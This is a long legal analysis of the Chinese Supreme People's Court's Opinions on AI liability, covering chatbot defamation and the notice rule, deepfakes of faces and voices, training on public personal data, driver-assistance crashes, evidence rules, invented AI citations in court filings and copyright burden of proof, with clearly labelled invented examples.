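I would expect any SPC policy document on a subject this prominent to include the Party's instructions, so their presence here does not reveal much. The same instructions applied to the legislature and the ministries, which had still not produced an AI law. The instructions help explain why the SPC wanted to act on AI, but not why it acted before the other bodies.

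The second reason was to ensure that courts apply the law correctly and consistently. This reason has more independent support. Covington had noticed the two approaches to liability months before the Opinions came out, and Zhao also sees consistency between courts as their purpose. Finder says the practical motive for the document was the growing number of AI cases and the need for consistent guidance on them without a comprehensive law.

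The third reason was to support industry. Tao compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. According to Zhao, the SPC made fault liability the general rule so that heavy liability would not discourage innovation while the industry is young. Courts in Beijing, Hangzhou and Nanjing had already looked for fault, so the rule was not a new concession to companies. Its main benefit to them is that they have less reason to worry that a court will hold them liable without fault.

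### Could judges have refused to decide?

The SPC's defenders often say it had no choice. Cheng Zijiao argues in Beijing News's *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026) that disputes will arise before an AI law is passed, and that judges cannot refuse a case just because no statute covers it. On this view, the SPC was filling a gap, not getting ahead of the legislature. Cheng does not cite a law for the claim about judges.

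Some other countries forbid judges to refuse to decide a case because the law is silent. Article 4 of the French Civil Code, for example, makes a judge who does so liable to prosecution. China's Civil Code has no such article, but several Chinese provisions together come close to the same result. Under Articles 122 and 126 of the Civil Procedure Law, a court must accept a civil suit if the plaintiff has a direct interest in it, names a specific defendant, makes a specific claim based on facts and reasons, and files in a court with jurisdiction. None of these conditions requires a statute about the technology involved.

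Once the case is open, Article 10 of the Civil Code requires the judge to apply the law, and allows custom where the law has no rule, provided the custom does not violate public order and good morals. In a 2022 judicial interpretation, the SPC added that judges may apply the Code's basic principles when they find no specific provision. They rarely need those principles in an AI case, because the Code's general rule on fault applies to harm of almost any kind. The judges in Li's case could use the ordinary law of reputation.

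The SPC has postponed some types of cases before. In September 2001 it told lower courts to temporarily stop accepting investors' claims over insider trading, market manipulation and false statements, because neither legislation nor the courts were ready for them. It began allowing claims over false statements in January 2002. In principle it could have postponed AI cases too, but the delay would have been hard to justify to victims of harms such as fake sex videos.

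Cheng is therefore roughly right about judges, but it doesn't follow that the SPC had to write general rules. The courts in Nanjing had to decide Li's case, and they did so without the Opinions. The SPC could have let such judgments accumulate and published the best ones as examples. Its wish for consistency is the most convincing explanation available for why it issued 24 articles instead.

### Other explanations

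Finder thinks the SPC chose opinions over a judicial interpretation because interpretations are meant to last and are often slow to draft. Opinions would then suit a technology that changes every few months, but they may not be much faster to draft. Zhang Jun has said that interpretations and normative documents both take a relatively long time compared with publishing cases, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2025 Year-End Supreme People’s Court Typical Cases*. The Opinions took between eight and 20 months, depending on when in 2025 the group began.

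The SPC may also have wanted a document it could easily revise. The drafters said they would make formal rules on the unsettled questions only when conditions were ripe, which suggests they wanted to stay flexible. But none of the officials quoted here gave ease of revision as the reason for choosing opinions. It would also explain only why the SPC did not write an interpretation, not why it acted before the legislature.

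A better explanation is that the SPC had less to settle. A comprehensive AI law would probably have to specify which agency is in charge, and perhaps which products need a permit. The SPC could ignore both questions because it was writing only for judges. It could also leave out the copyright questions on which the drafters disagreed and still produce a useful document. This too is an inference, but it fits what the SPC left out and the lack of progress on the AI law.

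The legislature may well have been content for the court to act first. Finder surmises that the SPC consulted the NPCSC's Legislative Affairs Commission to make sure it agreed, though neither body has confirmed this. If the SPC did consult the Commission, it was not competing with the legislature, and the Opinions might even serve as a trial run for the liability chapter of a future law.

Finder also suspects that the SPC timed the release to fit Xi's official visit to the United States, where AI regulation was on the agenda. No official source says this, but Tao's remark about offering "Chinese judicial wisdom" to the world suggests that the SPC had a foreign audience in mind. Still, the visit can explain only the date, because the SPC had already announced in April that it was hurrying to finish the draft.

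## How does the court get AI liability rules out of existing statutes?

The drafters use much the same method throughout Part Two of the Opinions. They start with a statute's rule, ask whether an AI case fits it, and add factors for judges to weigh in applying it. In Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026), Sun Haoliang, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, calls this "translating" the rules. Some translations are nearly word for word, while others, especially the one for chatbots, stretch the original rule considerably.

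### Fault as the default

The first paragraph of Civil Code Article 1165 sets out fault liability. The second paragraph provides for presumed fault, and Article 1166 for liability without fault, but these two rules apply only where "the law" (法律) says so. Here that means a statute, so neither a ministry nor the SPC can extend them to new kinds of cases.

Article 3 of the Opinions, which makes Article 1165(1) of the Civil Code the default for AI, follows almost automatically from this. People's Court Daily reports that the drafters thought the Code required different standards for different kinds of AI harm.

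The new part of Article 3 is a list of factors for deciding whether someone was at fault, and how badly:

- the setting in which people used the AI;
- how autonomous it was;
- how transparent the technology and the information about it were;
- the potential risks and how widely they could spread;
- what the developer, provider and similar parties did to prevent or reduce harm, and what was technically possible;
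- how far the user could foresee and control the harm.

A chatbot might falsely describe an accountant as a convicted fraudster. If the company promotes the chatbot as a way to look people up, it should expect users to believe the answers, so a court could demand more checking from it than from a company that sells a tool for writing crime novels. It would also count against the company if a workable filter for claims about criminal records existed and the company did not use it. This factor may turn out stricter than the test in the Hangzhou university case, where measures common in the industry were enough, because a whole industry can neglect an available precaution.

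The SPC did not rank the factors, and some can count for or against the company. A highly autonomous system leaves the company with less control over each answer, which suggests less fault, but the company chose to release a system it could not closely control, which suggests more. Fang, who otherwise welcomes the Opinions, complains that the standard for judging fault is still hard to apply. Two judges could apply the same factors and reach opposite results, but they would have to address the same questions, which makes it easier for a higher court to see where they disagree.

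### Statutes that change the standard

Article 3 refers to the PIPL, the Product Quality Law and the Road Traffic Safety Law without article numbers, so a judge has to find the relevant provisions. In the PIPL, the relevant provision is Article 69, which requires a company to pay damages when its handling of personal information infringes someone's rights in that information and causes harm, unless the company proves it was not at fault. The person still has to show the infringement, the harm and the link between them.

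| Claim | Main statutory source | When the defendant is liable |
|---|---|---|
| False statement by a chatbot | Civil Code, Article 1165(1) | If the victim proves fault |
| Damages for a cloned face or voice | Civil Code, Article 1165(1) | If the victim proves fault |
| Misuse of personal information | PIPL, Article 69 | Unless the company disproves fault |
| Harm from a defective product | Civil Code, Articles 1202 and 1203; Product Quality Law | If the victim proves a defect; the maker's fault is irrelevant |
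| Car hitting a pedestrian | Road Traffic Safety Law, Article 76 | Even without fault, but then for no more than 10% of the loss that compulsory insurance leaves uncovered |

The table covers compensation. A Chinese court can generally order someone to stop an infringement without finding fault, so a person whose face appears in a fake video does not have to prove negligence to have it taken down.

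One set of facts can fit more than one row. A fake video of a real person uses that person's likeness, and a face is also personal information. The victim would have good reason to sue under the PIPL as well, because the company would then have to disprove fault. The SPC did not address this overlap in Article 3. If courts readily accept such claims, victims may have to prove fault in fewer AI cases than the article suggests.

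### Faces, voices and the dead

The Civil Code needed the least adaptation for digital likenesses. The legislature passed it in 2020, when deepfakes were already a known problem, and Article 1019 forbids infringing someone's likeness by forging it with information technology. The article also forbids making, using or publishing a person's likeness without consent, unless the law makes an exception, as it does for certain uses in news reporting. Article 1023 extends these protections to voices where they fit.

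In Article 4 of the Opinions, the SPC applied these rules to generative AI. A person can sue if someone uses AI to process their name or likeness without consent, creates a digital figure that others can recognise as them, and uses and publishes it. For a voice, the defendant must have used the person's voice as training material and imitated its timbre, intonation and way of speaking, and the result must be recognisable. Using the figure or voice to show misbehaviour or spread lies can also infringe the reputation of the person imitated, or of someone else being talked about.

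Article 4's wording leaves some cases out. It refers only to figures that someone has used and published, so it does not cover a fake nude image of a colleague that the maker never shows to anyone. The colleague can still rely on the Civil Code, which also forbids making the image. A synthetic voice that an engineer tunes by hand to sound like a famous actor, without training on the actor's recordings, is a harder case. Article 4 does not describe such a voice, so the actor would have to argue directly from Article 1023.

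The SPC drew its rule on digital figures of dead people from Civil Code Article 994. Because a dead person has no rights to enforce, that article lets the spouse, children and parents sue over harm to the person's name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy or remains. Other close relatives can sue only if there is no surviving spouse, child or parent. Under Article 4 of the Opinions, relatives can use this right against anyone who makes or uses a digital figure of the dead person without permission and so harms the person's name, likeness or reputation. Neither article mentions a dead person's voice, but both lists are open-ended and a court could easily include it. The SPC also did not address disagreements within a family, such as when a widow hires a company to recreate her husband and his parents object.

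### Public personal information in training data

Article 6 of the Opinions closely follows PIPL Article 27. Under the statute, a company may handle personal information within a reasonable scope if the person has made it public or someone else has lawfully done so. The person can explicitly refuse, and the company needs consent if the use would significantly affect the person's rights and interests. The SPC applied these rules to training AI models and added that such use "generally" does not infringe.

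The statute does not define "reasonable scope", and People's Court Daily calls the phrase a persistent difficulty for judges. The SPC gave judges three groups of factors. The first is whether the purpose of using the information is necessary and appropriate for what the model does. The second is the type of information, its sensitivity and its possible effect on the person. The third is the setting in which the person made the information public, and the uses they could reasonably have expected.

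Suppose a hospital website lists a doctor's name and specialism, and the doctor has also written about their depression on a public forum for patients. A developer collects both pages to train a general-purpose chatbot. The developer can easily defend using the hospital page, because it exists to tell strangers about the doctor and contains nothing sensitive. The forum post is harder to defend using, because it concerns the doctor's health and the doctor probably expected its readers to be other patients. If the post dates from 2012, the doctor could add that almost nobody then expected a company to train a chatbot on it. That argument would apply to much of the older internet, so courts may be reluctant to accept it for less sensitive information.

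If a court decides that the developer went beyond a reasonable scope, PIPL Article 69 applies, and the developer must prove that it was not at fault. The doctor benefits only after showing that the post was in the training data, which is often the hardest part. The right to refuse is similarly hard to use because few people know which companies have collected their posts. The SPC did not explain in Article 6 how a person should refuse, or what a developer must do if the refusal arrives after training.

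The article protects only training, and other uses of the same public information can lead to liability. Under Article 5, using AI to uncover private facts about someone by tracking and analysing their public phone numbers and social media accounts infringes their privacy.

### The notice rule for chatbots

The statute fits less well when a chatbot makes a false statement about someone or reveals private information about them. The drafters started from the notice rule in Civil Code Article 1195, which the legislature wrote for services that carry other people's posts. Under that rule, the victim sends the platform preliminary evidence of the infringement and proof of identity. The platform must promptly forward the notice to the user who posted the material and take necessary measures, such as deleting it or disabling links to it. If the platform fails to act in time, it is liable together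 with the user for the additional harm.

A chatbot's answer has no separate author that the company could forward the complaint to. Sun points out that the answer also does not exist on a server until the model generates it, so the victim often has no link to send and the company has nothing to delete. In Article 7, the SPC therefore instead requires the company to "stop generating" the infringing content after a notice. If a user maliciously prompted the model to produce it, the necessary measures also include blocking those prompts.

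Links are the usual way to identify a post, but Article 1195 requires only preliminary evidence and the person's real identity. The SPC repeated these two requirements almost exactly, so not requiring a web address, which Sun presents as a second change, is a smaller change than it sounds.

Article 7 covers two situations, and the statute supports them to different degrees. In the first, a user maliciously induces the model to defame someone, so there is a wrongdoer other than the company, much as there is on a social network. The SPC cites Article 1195 directly for this. In the second, the model makes up the falsehood on its own, and the SPC cites no article. People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* describes the notice rule as applying here "by reference", meaning that judges apply it to a situation it was not written for.

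The drafters' justification was that harm from generative AI closely resembles ordinary online infringement in the parties involved, the values at stake and the circumstances. Stated so generally, this is not very convincing, because a chatbot and a platform differ mainly in who produces the content. Zhou Jiahai, of the SPC's Research Office, gave a better argument at the press conference, which Cheng reports. A model's output depends on its training data, its parameters and the user's prompt. The company cannot know in advance everything users will type, and there are far too many answers for it to predict, review and intercept each one. But once someone reports a particular false answer to the company, it can and should act. Platforms have the same problem with the posts of millions of users, which is largely why the notice rule exists.

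Zhou's argument works well for individual answers but less well for types of answer. An AI company trains or selects the model and sets its filters. It may not foresee that its chatbot will accuse a particular accountant of fraud, but it can foresee that a chatbot will sometimes invent criminal records, and it can take precautions before anyone complains. A social network has no comparable influence over what its users believe about their neighbours. The agency rules on generative AI also give providers the responsibilities of content producers, which weakens the case for treating them like platforms.

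Article 7 makes a provider liable if it fails to act after receiving a notice, but the text does not exclude liability in other circumstances. This leaves open whether a company is safe until it receives a notice. On one possible reading, the victim can still use the general rule in Article 3 to prove that the company was careless from the start. The Nanjing courts reasoned this way when they held that Baidu should have checked its AI answer about the lawyer Li Xiaoliang. On the other reading, the notice rule is a safe harbour, as Chinese lawyers commonly call it, and a company that responds promptly is not liable. The instruction in Article 7's heading that judges be "prudent" in finding providers liable favours the second reading. The first fits better with the view of the adjudication committee, which did not want companies to feel safe when they ignore obvious infringements.

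### The red-flag rule

Under Article 1197 of the Civil Code, a platform is liable together with its user if it knows or should know that the user is infringing someone's rights through its service and does not take necessary measures. This applies even if nobody has sent the platform a notice. Lawyers call this the red-flag rule because it covers obvious infringements.

The Opinions contain no article on using Article 1197 against AI companies, but the adjudication committee said that courts "will not exclude" doing so, according to People's Court Daily. A published commentary on the Opinions by members of the drafting group also addresses the point.

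The newspaper doesn't explain why the SPC left the rule out of the text. One likely reason is that the SPC didn't need to include it. Article 1197 is already law and applies wherever its terms are met, and cases involving malicious users fit those terms well. For example, the operator of an app that advertises that it can put any woman's face into a sex video should know what users will do with it, and could hardly claim to be waiting for complaints.

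Article 1197 fits a chatbot's own mistakes much less well, because it also assumes a user who infringes someone's rights. To cover them explicitly, the SPC would have had to extend a second platform rule by analogy, this time to make companies liable sooner. That would probably have alarmed the industry, since a company that knows its model sometimes invents criminal convictions "should know", in a sense, about all of them. Leaving this extension unwritten lets judges use it in extreme cases without encouraging them to use it in ordinary ones, but neither companies nor victims can tell from the Opinions where the limit is. Whether the SPC had the power to extend the notice rule depends on the boundary between interpreting a statute and amending it.

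### Example: a false conviction

The following facts are invented. On 1 March a chatbot starts telling anyone who asks about the accountant that a court convicted her of fraud. On 8 March a client reads this and cancels a 40,000-yuan contract. On 10 March the accountant sends the company screenshots, a police certificate showing that she has no criminal record, and a copy of her identity card. A second client, with a 60,000-yuan contract, asks the chatbot about her on 2 April.

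| Loss | Company stops the answer on 12 March | Company stops the answer on 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| First contract, 40,000 yuan | She bears it, unless she proves that the company was already at fault | Uncertain |
| Second contract, 60,000 yuan | No loss, because the client never sees the false answer | The company pays |

If the company acts on 12 March, two days after the notice, it has almost certainly met its duty under Article 7. To recover the first 40,000 yuan, the accountant would need to persuade the court that the notice rule is not a complete safe harbour. She would then have to prove under Article 3 that the company was careless before 10 March, perhaps by showing that competitors filtered claims about criminal records and the company did not.

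If the company waits until 20 April, it will have taken 41 days to act. The SPC set no deadline in Article 7, but few judges would accept such a long delay when the accusation is serious and the evidence against it is clear. The second client saw the answer 23 days after the notice. A diligent company would have stopped the answer by then, so the delay caused the loss of 60,000 yuan. If the client had asked on 11 March, the company might have escaped liability for that contract even though it was slow later, because even a prompt company could have needed more than a day to stop the answer.

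The amount owed for the first contract is uncertain because the statute and the Opinions are worded differently. Under Article 1195, a platform that acts too slowly after a notice is liable only for the additional harm, which here would be 60,000 yuan. For content that a model generates on its own, the Opinions make the provider liable for "the harm caused", without that limit, so a court could award the full 100,000 yuan. The lower figure seems more likely because the company's only proven failure came after the notice, and the SPC gave no sign that it meant to treat AI companies more harshly than the Code treats platforms.

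The content of the notice matters as well as its date. If she had only pressed a "report this answer" button on 10 March and sent proof of her identity on 5 April, the company could argue that it received no valid notice until after the second client had left. She could reply that the earlier report alerted the company to the problem, so the red-flag rule should apply. If the company blocked the word "fraud" next to her name and the chatbot then called her an embezzler, a court might have to decide whether the company had really stopped generating the infringing content, and what more it could have done with the technology available.

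If a rival deliberately prompted the chatbot to invent the conviction and sent the answer to both clients, the rival would owe her the full 100,000 yuan. The company would share liability for the 60,000 yuan if it could have prevented the second loss by blocking the rival's prompts after the notice. She could then collect that sum from either the rival or the company.

### Defective AI products

The maker of a defective product is easier to hold liable than the provider of a chatbot, because Civil Code Article 1202 makes it pay for harm the defect causes, however careful it was. Article 1203 lets the victim sue the seller instead, and the maker and seller can then settle who bears the cost. The Product Quality Law defines a defect as an unreasonable danger to people or property. It also frees makers from liability if the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical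 knowledge available when the product went on sale.

Liability therefore depends largely on whether an AI system is a product. The SPC's presentation of the Opinions lists a definition of AI products among the document's main contributions. Sun bases the distinction on physical form. A self-driving car can injure people directly, so product liability applies to it. Generative AI mainly puts out information, so in principle its provider is liable only for fault. Sun argues that even in high-risk fields such as medicine and finance, the provider owes a higher duty of care but is still liable only for fault. The Hangzhou court had reached a similar result by treating the chatbot as a service.

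Sun's test is easy to apply, but it can give different results in cases that look alike. If software miscalculates the dose in a hospital's infusion pump, the patient can sue the pump's maker without proving fault. If a nurse gets the same wrong dose from a medical chatbot and sets the pump by hand, the patient has to prove that someone was careless. The justification for the difference is that the nurse had a chance to notice the error, but it weakens as hospitals come to rely on such tools and staff check them less.

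Judges also need a way to identify a defect in a machine whose behaviour changes after it leaves the factory. According to Sun, under the Opinions they should consider the product's nature and purpose, its capacity to learn on its own, and how much control the user has over it. A household robot that learns to open a child-proof cupboard may have had no identifiable flaw when it was sold. Under the second factor, a court can treat the robot's ability to learn something so dangerous as the defect. The maker could still argue that nobody could have discovered the danger at the time, and the SPC could not remove that defence because it comes from a statute.

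### Crashes with driver assistance

Most of the vehicle cases in Chinese courts concern driver assistance, in which a person remains responsible for driving while the car steers, brakes and accelerates. China's national standard ranks automation from level 0 to level 5. In Legal Daily's *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单* (2026), Qi Ming, a legal specialist at the carmaker Geely, explains that systems up to level 2 only assist the driver. The same article cites a July 2026 industry ministry figure that 70.5% of new cars had level 2 assistance. The first level 3 cars, which can drive themselves under certain conditions, had only begun to use public roads in limited areas.

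The SPC had already addressed drivers' criminal liability in February 2026, when it published a guiding case (a judgment it selects as a model for other courts) on dangerous driving. The driver remains legally responsible while an assistance system is on, even after leaving the driver's seat, according to Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026). The case did not address whether the carmaker might have to pay for part of the damage.

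In the Opinions, the SPC applied the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law to compensation for crashes, whether the car is self-driving or only assists its driver. If a defect caused the crash, the victim can claim against the maker or seller under product liability. If a defect and a driver's mistake combined to cause the same harm, the SPC told courts to support victims who sue the driver together with the maker or seller under Civil Code Article 1172 and other provisions, as the state broadcaster reported in *最高法明确智能驾驶汽车致损责任承担规则* (2026).

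Some driver-assistance systems switch themselves off about a second before impact, which lets the carmaker argue that the human was driving when the car crashed. Liu Xi (2026), a reporter for National Business Daily, suggests in *“临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台* that the Opinions may end this way of shifting the blame. That is a little optimistic, because the argument no longer fully protects the carmaker if the victim can prove a defect, but switching off is not a defect in itself. A court would have to ask whether the system warned the driver early enough and whether it should have recognised the danger sooner.

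To answer such questions, the court needs the car's data, which the carmaker usually controls. The SPC confirmed that courts can require makers, sellers and operators to hand over genuine and complete records of what the system did, as far as the case requires. Misleading advertising could also affect how the court divides blame after a crash, since a driver who believed an advertisement for "self-driving" has a better excuse for looking away.

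### Example: a loss of 1,000,000 yuan

In another invented example, a driver on a motorway turns on level 2 assistance and starts reading messages on a phone. Because of a software defect, the system fails to recognise a stationary van, and the car hits the van and seriously injures a worker beside it. The worker did nothing wrong. After compulsory insurance has paid its share, a loss of 1,000,000 yuan remains.

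Article 1172 applies when two or more parties act separately and cause the same harm. Shen Weixing told 央视新闻 that each party pays according to its share of the responsibility, or an equal share if the court cannot easily determine the proportions. Suppose the court assigns 60% of the responsibility to the driver, who would have seen the van in time by watching the road, and 40% to the carmaker because of the defect. The driver pays 600,000 yuan and the carmaker 400,000. If the court cannot separate the two causes from the data, each pays 500,000.

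The driver is liable for carelessness, while the carmaker is liable for a defect whether or not it was careless. This makes it awkward to divide liability by the fault of the driver and of the product, as Fang describes it, so in practice the court has to compare how much each contributed to the crash. Reading messages at motorway speed would weigh heavily against the driver. So would using a device to defeat the car's check that the driver is paying attention, and Article 20 of the Opinions names crashes involving such devices as possible crimes.

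Under Article 1172, each defendant owes only its own share. If the driver has no money and no further insurance, the worker receives 400,000 yuan from the carmaker and cannot demand the other 600,000 from it. Article 1171, by contrast, covers separate acts that would each have been enough to cause all the harm. It makes the defendants jointly liable, so the worker could collect the full 1,000,000 yuan from the carmaker. The SPC's reference to "other provisions" could allow courts to apply Article 1171, but that article would seldom fit a crash with level 2 assistance. An attentive driver can often make up for a defect, and a working system can often make up for an inattentive driver, so neither cause would have been enough alone.

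If the driver had additional insurance, the insurer might pay first and then try to recover money from the carmaker. The Beijing Financial Court, a local insurance regulator and the national insurance association expect such disputes and covered them in an analysis they published on 21 October 2026.

The legislature has also begun to act on self-driving cars. In late August 2026, about two weeks before the SPC published the Opinions, the NPCSC gave a first reading to a revised Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on them. When a car breaks a traffic rule with its self-driving function on, the maker or importer would have to answer for it, unless it could prove the function had nothing to do with the violation. Cars that only assist their drivers would remain under the ordinary rules. Wang Lina (2026) stresses in the Caijing article *自动驾驶出事，找谁赔？立法司法双重破解千亿责任迷局* that answering for the violation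 would not automatically make the carmaker liable for compensation. Even if the draft becomes law in this form, the injured worker's 1,000,000 yuan would still depend on the Civil Code.

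## What do the procedure, copyright and cybersecurity laws contribute?

A right to compensation is little use to someone who cannot prove what happened inside a company's model. The Civil Procedure Law and the rules of evidence that the SPC wrote years before the Opinions help most with this problem. In copyright cases, the SPC went further and set out what AI developers themselves must prove. The Cybersecurity Law has little effect on private lawsuits, although it comes second in the preamble's list of statutes.

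### The company has the evidence

When the accountant sues over the chatbot's false claim that she was convicted of fraud, she may have only screenshots. The company has the logs of what users asked and what the chatbot answered, the training records, and the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. She needs the logs to show how many people saw the claim, and the company's internal records to show that it knew of the problem or skipped a precaution. Sun warns that if courts applied the traditional rules of proof rigidly, victims would be unable to enforce their rights.

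Under Article 67 of the Civil Procedure Law, each party must produce evidence for its own claims. Chinese law has no general procedure that lets litigants demand documents from each other before trial, as American litigants can. A party who, for objective reasons, cannot obtain evidence has to ask the court to collect it. Under Article 84, the court can also preserve evidence that might disappear, in urgent cases even before the lawsuit begins. Evidence about a chatbot can disappear quickly, because an update can change its answers overnight and the company may delete old logs. The Opinions include both the power to collect evidence and the power to preserve it.

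The company might still refuse to hand anything over, so the SPC relied on adverse inference, which lets a court hold that refusal against the company. According to Sun, if a party controls electronic data and withholds it without good reason, the court can presume that the other side's claim is true. This sounds broader than the existing rule in the SPC's 2019 judicial interpretation on civil evidence, which lets the court accept the other party's account of what the withheld record contains, rather than its whole case.

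Suppose the accountant asks for the logs from March and April and says they show that the false answer went to 300 users. If the company refuses, the court can accept the figure of 300. The refusal doesn't establish that the company was careless, because the logs would not have shown that. If the company had destroyed the logs to stop her using them, the 2019 provisions would let the court go further and accept the fact she wanted to prove with them. Trade secrecy is a weak excuse, since the parties can examine confidential records in closed session.

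Knowing what to ask for may be harder. To get an order for a document, a party has to identify it, explain why it matters and give grounds for believing the other side has it. An outsider may not know whether the company keeps a list of earlier complaints or tests its model for invented crimes. The duty in Article 17 to guide the parties on what to prove could help if the judge knows what records an AI company usually keeps.

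Many judges will not know, so the SPC also told them in Article 17 to use specialists. People's Court Daily lists four kinds. People's assessors are members of the public who sit alongside judges, and a court can choose one with a technical background. Appraisers carry out tests and report the results. Expert assistants appear for one of the parties and challenge the other side's technical claims. Technical investigators work for the court. They can question the parties and give the judges a written opinion, but they cannot vote on the outcome.

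The SPC's 2019 rules on technical investigators cover intellectual property cases. Article 17 of the new AI rules applies to AI disputes generally, so a judge could now ask an investigator to help with the accountant's claim over her reputation, though a county court may have trouble finding one.

### Blockchain records and AI output

The SPC gave judges tests for the technical evidence that some plaintiffs submit. The test for blockchain records has a long history in Chinese courts. China Justice Observer describes an infringement case that a Hangzhou court decided on 27 June 2018. An evidence platform had taken a screenshot of the offending web page, saved the page's source code and calculated a hash of the two, which is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the files. The platform then stored the hash on two public blockchains, where it would be hard to replace. The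 court admitted the evidence and held the defendant liable.

This method can show that a file has not changed since someone recorded it, but not that the file was genuine in the first place, because a faked screenshot can be hashed too. Sun reports that judges should therefore focus on whether the data was authentic before it went onto the blockchain and whether the platform was reliable. The SPC's 2021 rules on online litigation already covered both points, so the Opinions mostly restate existing rules on blockchain evidence.

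The test for AI-generated content is newer. Judges should consider how the user designed the prompt, how far the prompt shaped the result, and whether repeated tests give consistent answers. This test works well when a party offers AI output as proof of something else. If a songwriter submits a chatbot's opinion that a rival copied a melody, the judge should ask whether the prompt invited that conclusion and whether the chatbot would give the same opinion if asked again.

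A repeat test works less well when the output itself is the legal wrong. The prompt still matters, because a screenshot of the accountant's "conviction" proves little if she had asked for a crime story about herself. But a chatbot may accuse her in only one answer out of 50, and she can still lose a client over that answer. Baidu's search feature had described the lawyer Li Xiaoliang correctly a few days before it wrongly reported that he had been sentenced to prison. If courts demanded consistent results in such cases, companies would escape liability for the errors that are hardest to predict. The logs would be better evidence than a repeat test, especially if the company has since updated the model.

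### Fabricated evidence and invented cases

AI also makes it easier to cheat the court. Southern Metropolis Daily's *最高法答南都* (2026) reports that Si Yanli, a deputy head of the SPC's Research Office, described several methods at the press conference. A party might delete or alter the label that marks content as AI-generated, give the model special instructions, use inputs designed to make it fail, or show the court only selected results. For example, someone could ask a chatbot about themselves 200 times, save the one defamatory answer and sue the company over it. If the court finds that a party invented the facts of the case, it must dismiss the claim and can fine or detain that party.

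For fabricated evidence, the SPC pointed to Article 114 of the Civil Procedure Law, which already covers anyone who obstructs a trial by forging important evidence, whether a contract or a cloned voice. The penalties are a fine, detention or, if the act is a crime, prosecution. The same law caps fines at 100,000 yuan for individuals and 1 million yuan for organisations, and detention at 15 days. Under the Criminal Law, suing on invented facts carries up to seven years in prison in serious cases.

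Carelessness is more common than forgery. In a 2025 dispute over shares that one person held on behalf of another, the plaintiff's lawyer, surnamed Yang, gave a court in Beijing's Tongzhou district reference cases that AI had invented. Yang had not checked them, and the court criticised Yang severely in its judgment. Si said that courts had found a number of such invented cases.

The SPC responded with a duty to check and disclose AI-written filings, which covers reports of case research as well as court papers. Si added that nobody can escape responsibility by blaming an AI hallucination or arguing that the technology is neutral. At least one court had already required disclosure. In a 2025 ruling recorded in the University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas*, the Xiamen Maritime Court told lawyers in civil proceedings to fully disclose their use of AI.

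The duty has a weaker statutory basis than the penalties for forgery. Si derived it from the principle of good faith in litigation, which the Civil Procedure Law states in one general sentence. Si named no specific penalty for breaking it and said only that the person is responsible "in accordance with law". Article 114 fits these cases poorly, because an invented precedent is a false statement about the law rather than evidence about the facts, and a lawyer who trusted a chatbot did not intend to forge anything. Unless the lawyer acted deliberately, public criticism like Yang's may remain the usual result.

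### An injunction against a deepfake

A fake sex video can spread across the country in an afternoon, but an ordinary civil trial can take six months before any appeal, so even a plaintiff with good evidence may win too late. In Article 8 of the Opinions, the SPC told courts how to use a faster remedy from Article 997 of the Civil Code, which lets a person ask a court to order someone to stop violating their personality rights. The applicant needs evidence that the violation is happening or about to happen, and that without a prompt order the damage would be hard to repair.

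Si gave the example of someone using AI to put a person's face into sexual content to spread rumours. If the victim has evidence of this and would suffer such damage, the court can order the user to stop, Xinhua reports. The court can also order online platforms and AI providers to promptly take the measures needed to keep the harm from growing. For instance, a platform could take the content down, and an AI provider could block the prompts that produce it.

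The orders against companies are the more useful part, because the victim often doesn't know who made the video. They also slightly extend the statute. Article 997 provides for ordering "the actor" (行为人) to stop, which most naturally means the person committing the violation and doesn't obviously include a platform that only hosts the video. The extension is easy to defend, however, because the notice rule already requires the platform to act once the victim complains, and the injunction adds a court's authority to that duty.

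People's Court Daily explains that the drafters wrote Article 8 because victims of cloned faces and voices struggle to prove their case, cannot find anywhere to complain and face high legal costs. The injunction helps more with delay than with proof, because the victim still has to satisfy the court that the video is fake and shows them. They do not yet have to prove their financial loss or the company's fault. An order also can't remove copies from foreign websites whose owners ignore Chinese courts, or stop someone running an open-source model on a home computer.

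The SPC was already promoting these injunctions before the Opinions. In September 2025, He Xiaorong, an SPC vice-president, announced plans to enforce them more actively against online abuse and false accusations, according to MLex's *China's top court to step up injunction enforcement to protect personality rights* (2025). Article 8 extends that policy to AI without needing a new statute.

### Who proves that AI copied a work?

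In an ordinary copyright case, a Chinese court usually asks whether the defendant had access to the earlier work and whether the two works are substantially similar. An illustrator can show access by proving that the defendant bought her book. If an image generator produces a picture close to her drawing, access generally means that the drawing was in the training data, and only the developer knows whether it was.

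In Article 12, the SPC therefore required less initial proof from the copyright owner. Li Jian of the Third Civil Division told 刘 that the owner must produce preliminary evidence that this particular AI generated the content and that the content is substantially similar to the owner's work. A developer that denies infringement must then prove where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model operates, supporting its account with scientific theory if necessary. Li said the developer must prove this because the technology is complex and opaque, and nobody else can obtain the evidence.

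| Party | What it has to prove |
|---|---|
| Copyright owner | The AI generated the content, and the content is substantially similar to the work |
| Developer that denies infringement | The sources of the training data, the training process and how the model operates |
| User relying on an exception such as fair use | That the exception applies |

The last row comes from the Copyright Law. Under Article 59, a defendant who denies liability must prove that it had permission or that a statutory exception applies. Developers may also have to show that no copying took place, which goes beyond Article 59.

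Suppose the illustrator has published a drawing of a fox in a striped blue scarf. A stranger types "fox in winter" into an image generator and gets nearly the same fox. The illustrator submits her drawing, the generated image and a record of the prompt. If the developer can show that neither her drawing nor any copy of it was in the training data, the similarity may be a coincidence, and coincidental similarity is not infringement. If the developer has kept no usable records, it will probably lose on this point, which gives the industry a good reason to keep them.

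Even if the developer has the records, it may not want to disclose them, because they might show that the drawing was in the training data without her permission. She could then argue that the training itself infringed her copyright, a question the SPC left open. The developer may therefore prefer to settle.

Li mentioned only developers when explaining who must produce the training records. A small company that builds an app on another firm's model is a provider but doesn't have those records. The illustrator can sue the company under Article 12, but the company may be unable to defend itself without the developer's help. The court could collect the records from the developer or bring the developer into the case.

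Once copying is proved, the court must still decide who pays. 刘 reports that no party can escape liability just because an AI generated the content, but that each party's responsibility should match its control over the content and its duty of care. Judges consider the technology and business model, each party's role in generating the content, who supplied the training data, what precautions the parties took and who profited. If the stranger had uploaded 20 of the illustrator's drawings to teach the generator her style, much of the responsibility would shift from the developer to the stranger.

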